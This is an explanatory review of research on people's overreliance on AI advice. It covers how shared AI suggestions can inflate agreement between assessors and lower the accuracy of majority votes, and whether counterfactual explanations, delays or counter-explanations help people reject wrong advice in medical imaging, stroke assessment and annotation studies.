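The specialists' low starting accuracy may explain why their training protected them so little. Doctors find it hard to predict who will benefit from immunotherapy, so a specialist's own answer is a poor check on the AI's advice.

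## Agreement between assessors when the AI is right and when it is wrong

When a case has no reference judgement, high agreement between assessors usually counts as a sign that their scores are reliable. But if all the assessors see the same AI advice, they may agree only because they accepted the same wrong answer.

### How to measure agreement

Agreement between assessors measures how closely people's scores match one another, not how closely they match the reference judgement or the AI's advice. If the correct score for a movement is 2 but the AI and two therapists all give it a 1, the therapists agree with each other even though both are wrong.

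Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of scores that match. Three assessors form three pairs, so if two answer "full range" and one answers "limited range", agreement on that case is 33%.

Some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two assessors:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would match if each used the categories at the same rates but assigned them to cases at random. Suppose two therapists agree on 82% of movements. If both use each of two categories half of the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% and kappa is 0.64. If both answer "full range" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and kappa is zero. Fleiss' kappa applies this to larger groups, using the average share of matching pairs and the group's overall use of each category. For ordered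 scores, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

Another variant, PABAK, does not adjust for how unevenly people use the categories. With two categories, it is twice the observed agreement minus 1. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations of records of AI agents' work. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, for a PABAK of 0.853, and with the model 95.7% of the time. The higher figure does not show that the model was more accurate than the experts, because when one expert disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs of experts differ, while a model that matches the majority differs from only one of the three experts.

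In their stroke experiment, Lee and Chew used the F1 score to measure both accuracy and agreement. They give no formula for agreement, but the usual method treats one person's scores as the reference for another's. Either person can be the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall, which leaves the F1 for each score unchanged. With one common way of averaging, the result equals percentage agreement. F1 does not correct for agreement that occurs by chance.

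### Two assessors and one AI

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and two assessors are each right 80% of the time on their own. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Now both see the same AI advice. Each follows it with probability π and otherwise gives their own answer. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses this arrangement as a model of voters who share an "opinion leader". For people who are right with probability p on their own, the formulas are

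accuracy with right advice = p + π(1 − p)

accuracy with wrong advice = p − πp

agreement = accuracy² + (1 − accuracy)²

If the advice is wrong and each assessor follows it 80% of the time, each is right on 16% of cases (0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16). Both are right on about 3% of cases and both are wrong on about 71%, so they agree on about 73%.

| Advice | How often each assessor follows it | Accuracy | Agreement between assessors |
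|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% | 68% |
| Wrong | 50% | 40% | 52% |
| Wrong | 80% | 16% | 73% |
| Right | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Right | 80% | 96% | 92% |

Agreement can therefore be higher with wrong advice than with no advice, even though accuracy is much lower. The same can happen across a set of cases where the AI is sometimes right. If the AI is right on 37.5% of cases, as in Lee and Chew's experiment, and assessors follow it 80% of the time, their accuracy drops from 80% to 46% while their agreement rises from 68% to 80%.

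An AI can make assessors look more reliable even when it doesn't reduce their accuracy. If the AI and the assessors are each right 80% of the time, the assessors' accuracy stays at 80% when they use the AI, but their agreement rises to 88%. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it removes only the agreement expected from random scoring, not the agreement that comes from relying on the same AI. If both answers are equally common, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.77.

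### Why agreement on wrong advice can fall

If assessors go from following wrong advice 80% of the time to following it 50% of the time, their accuracy rises from 16% to 40% and their agreement with each other falls from 73% to 52%. Lower agreement between assessors when the AI is wrong can therefore mean that some of them have begun to reject its advice.

It can also mean that some have begun to accept it. In the example, agreement depends only on how far accuracy is from 50%, in either direction. Unaided assessors agree 68% of the time. If they start following wrong advice 37.5% of the time, accuracy and agreement both fall to 50%. If they follow it more often, agreement rises again. When they follow it 75% of the time, agreement is back to 68%, but accuracy is only 20%. A change in agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing accuracy.

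Real readers' accuracy can fall this much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms. The AI suggested a deliberately wrong rating for 12 of the mammograms. The table shows how the wrong suggestions affected accuracy, and the agreement that the formula above would give.

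| Readers | Correct ratings | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | fell from 79.7% to 19.8% | 68% before and after |
| Very experienced | fell from 82.3% to 45.5% | fell from 71% to 50% |

The implied figures are rough because they depend on the assumptions that every wrong rating matched the AI's suggestion and that all cases were equally hard. But they show how misleading agreement could be here, since when the AI's suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced readers would look more reliable than the very experienced ones despite being right less than half as often.

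The 80% accuracy that the example assumes for people may also be too high, because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, when one person had correctly disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second person judging alone rejected it only 47% of the time. Two people who are each right 47% of the time agree on about half of the cases. If they then follow wrong advice half of the time, their accuracy falls to about 24% and their agreement rises to 64%. When people judging alone are right less than half of the time, any acceptance of wrong advice makes them agree more.

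### A majority of three

Panels can correct individual mistakes if their members do not all make the same ones. If each of three assessors is right with probability a on a given kind of case, the majority is right with probability

3a² − 2a³

If three unaided assessors are each 80% accurate, their majority is right 90% of the time. If each follows wrong advice half of the time, individual accuracy falls to 40% and the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than one assessor alone. A panel of 11 would be right only 25% of the time. Adding members helps only if each is right more than half of the time, which here requires following wrong advice less than 37.5% of the time. A general condition in Karge's paper gives the same limit.

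When the AI is right and assessors follow its advice half of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 97%. With an AI that is right on 80% of cases, the panel is right 85% of the time overall, compared with 90% without the AI. Each member is still right 80% of the time, so testing assessors individually would not reveal the loss. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which many voters follow one source. The majority then gives the same answer as that source, and additional voters contribute little.

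One way to avoid this is to keep the judgements separate. In a procedure that Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers simulated this using ten existing datasets. On average, it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. But it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because people judging alone often made the same mistake as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was usually right.

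Shared advice does not always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The AI was right on 25. Some trainees had its help during training, some while diagnosing, some at both stages and some at neither. The researchers combined the answers into simulated committees of three and compared the committees' accuracy with the accuracy expected if members' errors were independent.

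| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, committees fell 5.1 points short of the independent benchmark, because trainees tended to misjudge the same scans. With AI help during diagnosis, the shortfall was 2.3 points. Trainees in this group disagreed with the AI in 67% of judgements where it was wrong and 23% where it was right. The AI probably corrected more shared mistakes than it introduced, because it was wrong on only five scans and trainees usually disagreed with it on those. Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers, who correctly rated only a fifth of mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, would probably have formed much worse committees.

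### Agreement in the stroke experiment

Lee and Chew compared how much participants agreed with one another before and after seeing the AI's score and explanation. When the AI was right, agreement rose with both displays, but the increase was significant only with salient features (p < 0.05 for therapists and p < 0.01 for laypeople). When the AI was wrong, the two displays had opposite effects on agreement.

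| Change in agreement on wrong advice (F1 points) | Salient features | Salient features and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | +1.4 | −7.9 |
| Laypeople | +8.0 | −15.3 |

Of these four changes, the paper reports a significance level only for the laypeople's drop with counterfactuals (p < 0.01).

Agreement among laypeople rose with salient features, but their accuracy on the same cases fell by 18 points, so they probably moved towards the AI's wrong scores together. Lee and Chew caution that higher agreement does not necessarily mean better performance.

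They interpret the lower agreement with counterfactuals as people diversifying their assessments. This fits their finding that participants rejected more wrong advice with counterfactuals than with salient features alone. However, accuracy when the advice was wrong also fell after people saw the counterfactuals. In the two-answer example, accuracy and agreement both fall when people who are mostly right begin to accept wrong advice. If they follow it 20% of the time, accuracy falls by 16 points and agreement by 14, close to the laypeople's losses of 14 and 15. The drop in agreement alone is therefore not evidence that counterfactuals made people reject wrong advice.

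The stroke task also has three possible scores, so assessors can reject the AI's score and still disagree about which score is correct. Suppose the correct score is 2 and the AI proposes 1. If 80% of assessors accept the 1, 10% choose 2 and 10% choose 0, two assessors agree 66% of the time. If acceptance falls to 60% and the rest split evenly between 2 and 0, agreement falls to 44%, but accuracy rises only from 10% to 20%.

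The changes may also come from very few answers. Seven therapists form 21 pairs, so five cases with wrong advice give at most 105 comparisons per display. If F1 here equals percentage agreement, an increase of 1.4 points corresponds to one or two of those comparisons.

In an earlier experiment on the same kind of task, Lee and colleagues (2020) treated higher agreement as a benefit. Seven therapists assessed videos, and their agreement was 0.66 with the video alone, 0.69 with the AI's predicted score added, and 0.71 with the score and an analysis of the patient's movement. Only the difference between 0.66 and 0.71 was significant. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so some of the extra agreement could be on wrong scores.

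### Radiologists and pathologists

Studies of medical images also tend to report agreement for all cases together. *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 without AI and 0.86 with it for Ki67, a marker used in breast cancer. AI did not raise agreement in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it.

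When readers agree more with each other after using AI, their agreement with a reference shows whether they also became more accurate. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports both measures. With AI, the average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736, while their average kappa with the reference rose from about 0.675 to 0.73, less than half as much. The pathologists became more accurate, but some of their additional agreement may have been on wrong diagnoses.

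In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% with AI, and their overall performance improved greatly. But readers followed the AI in 70% of cases where it missed a finding and 76% of cases where it reported one that was not there. The 76% figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that readers did not follow 30% of these false findings. If two readers each follow a false finding 76% of the time, independently of each other, both accept it 58% of the time, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation that the finding is real.

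Radiologists in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* seem to have stayed more independent. Agreement between them rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination with AI. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). So a group can agree more overall and still reject some wrong advice together. But the count leaves out wrong AI answers that most of the radiologists accepted, so it can't be used to calculate an overreliance rate.

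How often radiologists are right when they disagree with the AI also varies with their seniority. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. Agreeing more with the AI would therefore have corrected more mistakes for the junior residents than for the consultants.

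Agreement with the AI can also overstate its influence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (78%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. The pathologists may therefore have agreed on many of these wrong diagnoses without the AI. Because wrong advice made up only 2% of the readings, the overall agreement rate would barely reflect how the pathologists handled it.

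### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Researchers often have several people label the same texts, then treat the majority's labels as correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when annotators see suggestions from a language model. In the main experiment, crowd workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 labels such as distrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or as labels already highlighted.

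| Share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| All five annotators | 8% | 28–38% |

This task has no independent reference, because the labels are partly a matter of interpretation. If the reference is the labels chosen by a majority of annotators who worked without suggestions, about 60% of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong, and a majority of annotators who saw the suggestions accepted roughly two thirds or more of those wrong ones. The unaided majority could have missed correct labels that GPT-4 suggested, so accepting the suggestions may have improved some of the labels. Even so, Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions raises their agreement whether or not the suggestions are good.

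The suggestions also made one motive for vaccine decisions look almost five times as common. Majorities of unaided assessors found 4 excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

A model also scores higher against labels made with its help. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Reference judgements made this way would hide overreliance, because wrong advice that most annotators accepted would count as right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, avoided anchoring its annotators by showing them the model's output only after they had made their own first judgements.

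## Does a counterfactual make assessors think harder?

Lee and Chew added counterfactuals to their stroke display because they expected the text to make people review the AI's advice more analytically. Participants did reject more wrong advice with counterfactuals, but they could have done so for other reasons. The argument for counterfactuals as a prompt to think has four premises:

1. People accept wrong advice because they do not analyse it.
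2. A counterfactual makes them analyse it.
3. Analysis exposes the error.
4. People gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice.

If the first three are true, counterfactuals reduce overreliance. They improve decisions overall only if the fourth is true as well.

### Accepting advice without analysing it

The idea comes from dual-process theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered. It distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A therapist who sees the advice "full range" may accept it because nothing looks odd, without comparing it with the video.

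Cognitive forcing is interface design meant to prevent this. The interface might hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own, or make them wait before they see an explanation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted wrong advice significantly less often with cognitive forcing than when they simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

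A plain delay can also help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople 30 two-choice science questions. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one group, whenever a person's trust was above 8, the interface made them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before answering. These pauses reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The pause gave people no new information, so they must already have been able to catch some of the errors they would have missed without it.

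Higher bonuses had a similar effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), where participants looked for the exit from a maze with an AI's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The bonus did not make the mazes easier, so people probably checked more carefully when it was larger.

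But lack of analysis does not explain all overreliance. In Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study, some participants disagreed with the AI's explanation and still gave up their own correct answer. People also make many of the same mistakes as an AI when they judge cases without its advice, and thinking harder may not correct those mistakes.

Cognitive forcing also helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy demanding thinking) more than it helped others. If overreliance came only from a lack of analysis, we might expect the people least inclined to analyse to benefit most. The premise could still be right, though, because an interface that makes people wait cannot make them use the time to think.

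Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and skip the analysis and rely on the AI when checking is not worth the effort. In their view, cognitive forcing works by making it harder to simply accept the advice. On this account, a counterfactual that takes effort to understand could make checking less attractive.

### Whether extra time means analysis

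People can ignore a counterfactual, so it is not a cognitive forcing design in the usual sense. Participants in the stroke experiment had to score each video before they saw any advice, which is a common form of cognitive forcing. They did this with both displays, so any analysis that the counterfactuals prompted was in addition to this step.

The main evidence that counterfactuals prompted analysis is that decisions took 18 seconds longer on average. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, people read about 70 words in 18 seconds, so participants may have spent much of the extra time just reading the text. They may also have been confused. They found the display with counterfactuals more effortful and frustrating than the chart alone, but did not rate it significantly higher for insight.

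People can take longer over a decision without making a better one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

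Participants took much longer to decide with the extremely persuasive explanations, but were no more accurate. Explanations were similar in length across all three styles, and timing started only once the full text was on the screen, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the extra time. This analysis was exploratory, and times varied widely between people.

Average times cannot distinguish analysis from confusion in the stroke task, but more detailed timing data could help. If the extra time went into useful analysis, people should more often correct a mistake or keep a correct answer on the cases where they spent longer. They might also replay the part of the video that the counterfactual mentioned. If they were confused, they would spend longer on the text without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

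Explanations can draw attention away from the case. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

| Text shown with the verdict | Participants who opened all the evidence documents |
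|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's level of certainty | 55% |

People with a written explanation were therefore less likely to look at all the evidence, although they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Some may have found all they needed in the explanation, which summarised or quoted the documents. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors. This may be because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

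None of these texts was a counterfactual, but they show that a person can analyse an explanation closely while paying less attention to the case itself. An assessor would have to look at the case to find a misread input.

### The cost of checking a maze

The maze experiments tested whether explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI that named one of four exits. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests.

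Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. Another group got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up".

| Comparison | Maze size | Estimated difference in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, compared with drawn route | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
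| Answer only, compared with drawn route | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer only, compared with drawn route | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, compared with drawn route | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, compared with drawn route | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |

Positive estimates mean people overrelied more when they didn't see the drawn route. The estimates are probably in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the largest mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it.

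Following the AI's drawn route takes only slightly less effort than finding the exit in a small maze, but much less in a large one. The results fit this account, although the intervals for small and large mazes overlap and these comparisons do not directly test whether the benefit grew with maze size.

Written directions contain the same route as the drawing but are harder to check. In an exploratory analysis, they led to about as much overreliance as the answer alone.

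A smaller follow-up made the errors more obvious. Fifteen people worked on large mazes in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. If each saw three wrong answers, as the study's design implies, that is zero out of 45. Another 16 people saw the route stop at the wall. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but not clearly fewer than people who saw the full route.

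In an exploratory analysis of the large mazes, people with the drawn route made more correct decisions overall than people with only the answer. The route therefore did not simply make people more distrustful. The AI was right 80% of the time, so rejecting much more of its right advice would probably have lowered their accuracy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations by having them choose between more pay without an explanation and less pay with one. Participants gave up more pay for explanations that saved them more effort. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

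These results support the premise that analysis exposes errors, but only for an unusually good explanation. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, and anyone can check it against the maze. A counterfactual does not prove that the AI's answer is correct, so a therapist who learns that the answer would change at an elbow reading of 0.78 still has to judge from the video whether the elbow bent that far, and whether the model's rule makes sense.

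Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that SHAP and contrastive explanations give only a rough idea of how an AI reached its answer and do not necessarily show whether the answer is true. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a similar argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations are most useful when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer.

Lee and Chew's counterfactuals were also sentences full of numbers, more like the written directions in the maze experiment than the drawn route. If the maze results carry over, these sentences probably did little to make the advice easier to check. Something else may therefore have caused the large increase in rejected advice in the stroke experiment.

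### An error that no input reveals

Suppose the camera in the invented movement example has measured everything correctly. The score is again 0.66 and the advice is "full range". But the patient used the other hand to lift the weak arm, which the model does not measure. The reference judgement is "limited range" because the patient could not have raised the arm without help.

The counterfactuals are the same as before, so the cut-off for the elbow is 0.78. The therapist checks the video and finds that the elbow bent well past its cut-off. The other two readings are also correct. Each check seems to support the AI's answer, so analyzing the counterfactuals carefully could make her more confident in a wrong score.

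Showing more counterfactuals would not help. The correct score depends on the three measured inputs and on whether the patient had help, but the model's answer depends only on the measured inputs. If two patients had identical readings, but one lifted the arm alone and the other used their other hand to help, they would get the same advice and the same counterfactuals, although the advice would be right only for the first. Nobody could tell the two patients apart by studying the display alone.

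The counterfactual could still help if it prompts the therapist to rewatch the video, because she might notice the helping hand while checking the elbow. This is plausible when the missing fact is visible close to the joint the text mentions. It is less likely if the text mentions the trunk, and impossible if the video doesn't show the missing fact, for example that the patient took a painkiller beforehand.

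Telling the therapist to watch the video again would have the same advantage without directing her to one joint. If she found the error this way, it would be because she looked at the patient a second time, not because of the information in the counterfactual.

The house-price study by Röber and colleagues does not test this kind of error. In that study, interval counterfactuals no longer increased reliance once the researchers hid key features. Those participants lacked information about the case, while the therapist can see something the model does not measure.

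### Losing right advice

Even if people analyse the advice and find errors when given counterfactuals, counterfactuals may also lead them to reject good advice. Someone who looks harder for problems may see one where there is none. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

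The evidence on counterfactuals is mixed. In the recount of Lee and Chew's results, therapists shown counterfactuals rejected about 30 percentage points more of both wrong and right advice, so counterfactuals help them overall only if the AI is wrong nearly half of the time. Laypeople gained much more on wrong advice than they lost on right advice. Cau and Spano's exploratory loan results suggest a gain on wrong advice with almost no loss on right advice, but only if their regression used wrong advice as its reference category.

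A defender could argue that people who analyse advice well should recognise when it is right, and so should lose little. The loss among therapists would then suggest that they were not analysing the advice well. They may have lacked a practical way to check the numbers, or the text may have made the AI look less reliable.

### Reasons for an answer and reasons against it

Many explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, but showing reasons against it might do more to prevent overreliance. The table compares groups that saw advice with a written explanation to groups that saw advice without one. The d′ values are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

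| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer, used cars | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Reasons for the verdict, fact-checking | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Reasons for the level of certainty, fact-checking | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% | 0.98 → 1.03 |

The used-car figures come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That fall was not significant, but people accepted right advice significantly more often with explanations (p = 0.007). The two effects did not differ reliably, so the small rise in d′ is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

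In the fact-checking study, explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Reasons for the verdict slightly increased use of both right and wrong verdicts, and reasons for the level of certainty slightly reduced it, but these differences could be due to chance. The alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", so declining one did not always mean that the person thought it was wrong.

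Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence may have limited overreliance. That is reasonable, but every group had the evidence, so the study could not test it. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study, so the two are not independent evidence.)

Marusich and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations that argue for the AI's answer. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, but accuracy did not improve. In an exploratory comparison, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Explanations written to be more persuasive did not lead to more acceptance, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

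Srinivasan and Thomason tested the opposite approach. They used GPT-4o to generate counter-explanations, which kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. For a diagnosis of bronchitis, one reason might be a symptom that fits another disease better. They tested these explanations on the science questions, with one AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and another that was overconfident, and also with doctors who diagnosed written cases.

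The researchers focused on moments of high trust because people seemed to check the AI's advice less at those times. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When the interface showed counter-explanations only at moments of high trust, overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23% across the three settings, and accuracy improved by 8 to 20%.

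General distrust does not easily explain this result. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates also fell, by 19 to 36%. The largest fall in this sum exceeded the largest fall in overreliance, so underreliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. People there accepted more right advice as well as rejecting more wrong advice.

The small samples are one reason for caution, as each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The counter-explanations could also affect how much people trusted the AI later, so the moments of high trust in one group may not be comparable with those in another. Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less, and with the overconfident AI it led to worse decisions at high trust than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. Srinivasan and Thomason also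 could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour, so a working system would have to keep asking users how much they trust the AI.

Even if these results hold up, they may not apply to counterfactuals. A counter-explanation can bring in relevant knowledge, such as another disease that causes the same symptoms. The reasons against the AI's answer may be stronger when the answer is wrong, and people can use that difference to judge the answer. A counterfactual only describes how the model would respond to other inputs.

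People can also read the same counterfactual as a reason for or against the answer. A therapist who learns that the advice would change if the elbow reading fell from 0.9 to 0.78 may be reassured that the elbow is above the cut-off, or she may doubt the answer because so small a change would alter it. Her doubt helps only if the AI is wrong more often when a case is close to the cut-off.

### Forcing, cheaper checking or distrust

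People reject more wrong advice with counterfactuals, possibly because the text forces them to think about the case, makes errors easier to check, or makes them distrust all advice. An experiment could separate these possibilities by including some advice that is wrong because an input was misread, and some that is wrong because of something the model does not measure, even though the inputs are correct.

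| Account | Wrong advice, misread input | Wrong advice, unmeasured fact | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing | rejected more | rejected more | little change |
| Cheaper checking | rejected more | no change, or accepted more | no change, or accepted more |
| General distrust | rejected more | rejected more | rejected more |

The unmeasured fact would have to be visible in the video, because otherwise assessors could not find it however hard they thought. The counterfactual would also have to include the misread input, or it would not make that error any easier to check.

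Two more groups would make the test clearer. One would see no counterfactual but would have to wait as long as people usually spend on one. If this group did as well as the group that saw a relevant counterfactual, time to think would be enough to explain the benefit. The other would see a counterfactual of the same length about an input unrelated to the error. If it worked as well as the relevant one, easier checking could not be the reason. If both counterfactuals made people reject right and wrong advice more often without improving d′, general distrust would be the best explanation.

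The accounts can also be true together, or apply to different people. A text might help laypeople check a movement they could not score alone, but mainly make therapists, who can score it from the video, more distrustful.

Existing experiments are too small to settle this. Suppose counterfactuals reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35% when an input was misread, but had no effect when the model lacked a fact. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 340 independent judgements for each combination of error type and display, or 1,360 in total. If each therapist judged 20 cases with wrong advice, the study would need 68 therapists, almost ten times as many as took part in the stroke experiment.
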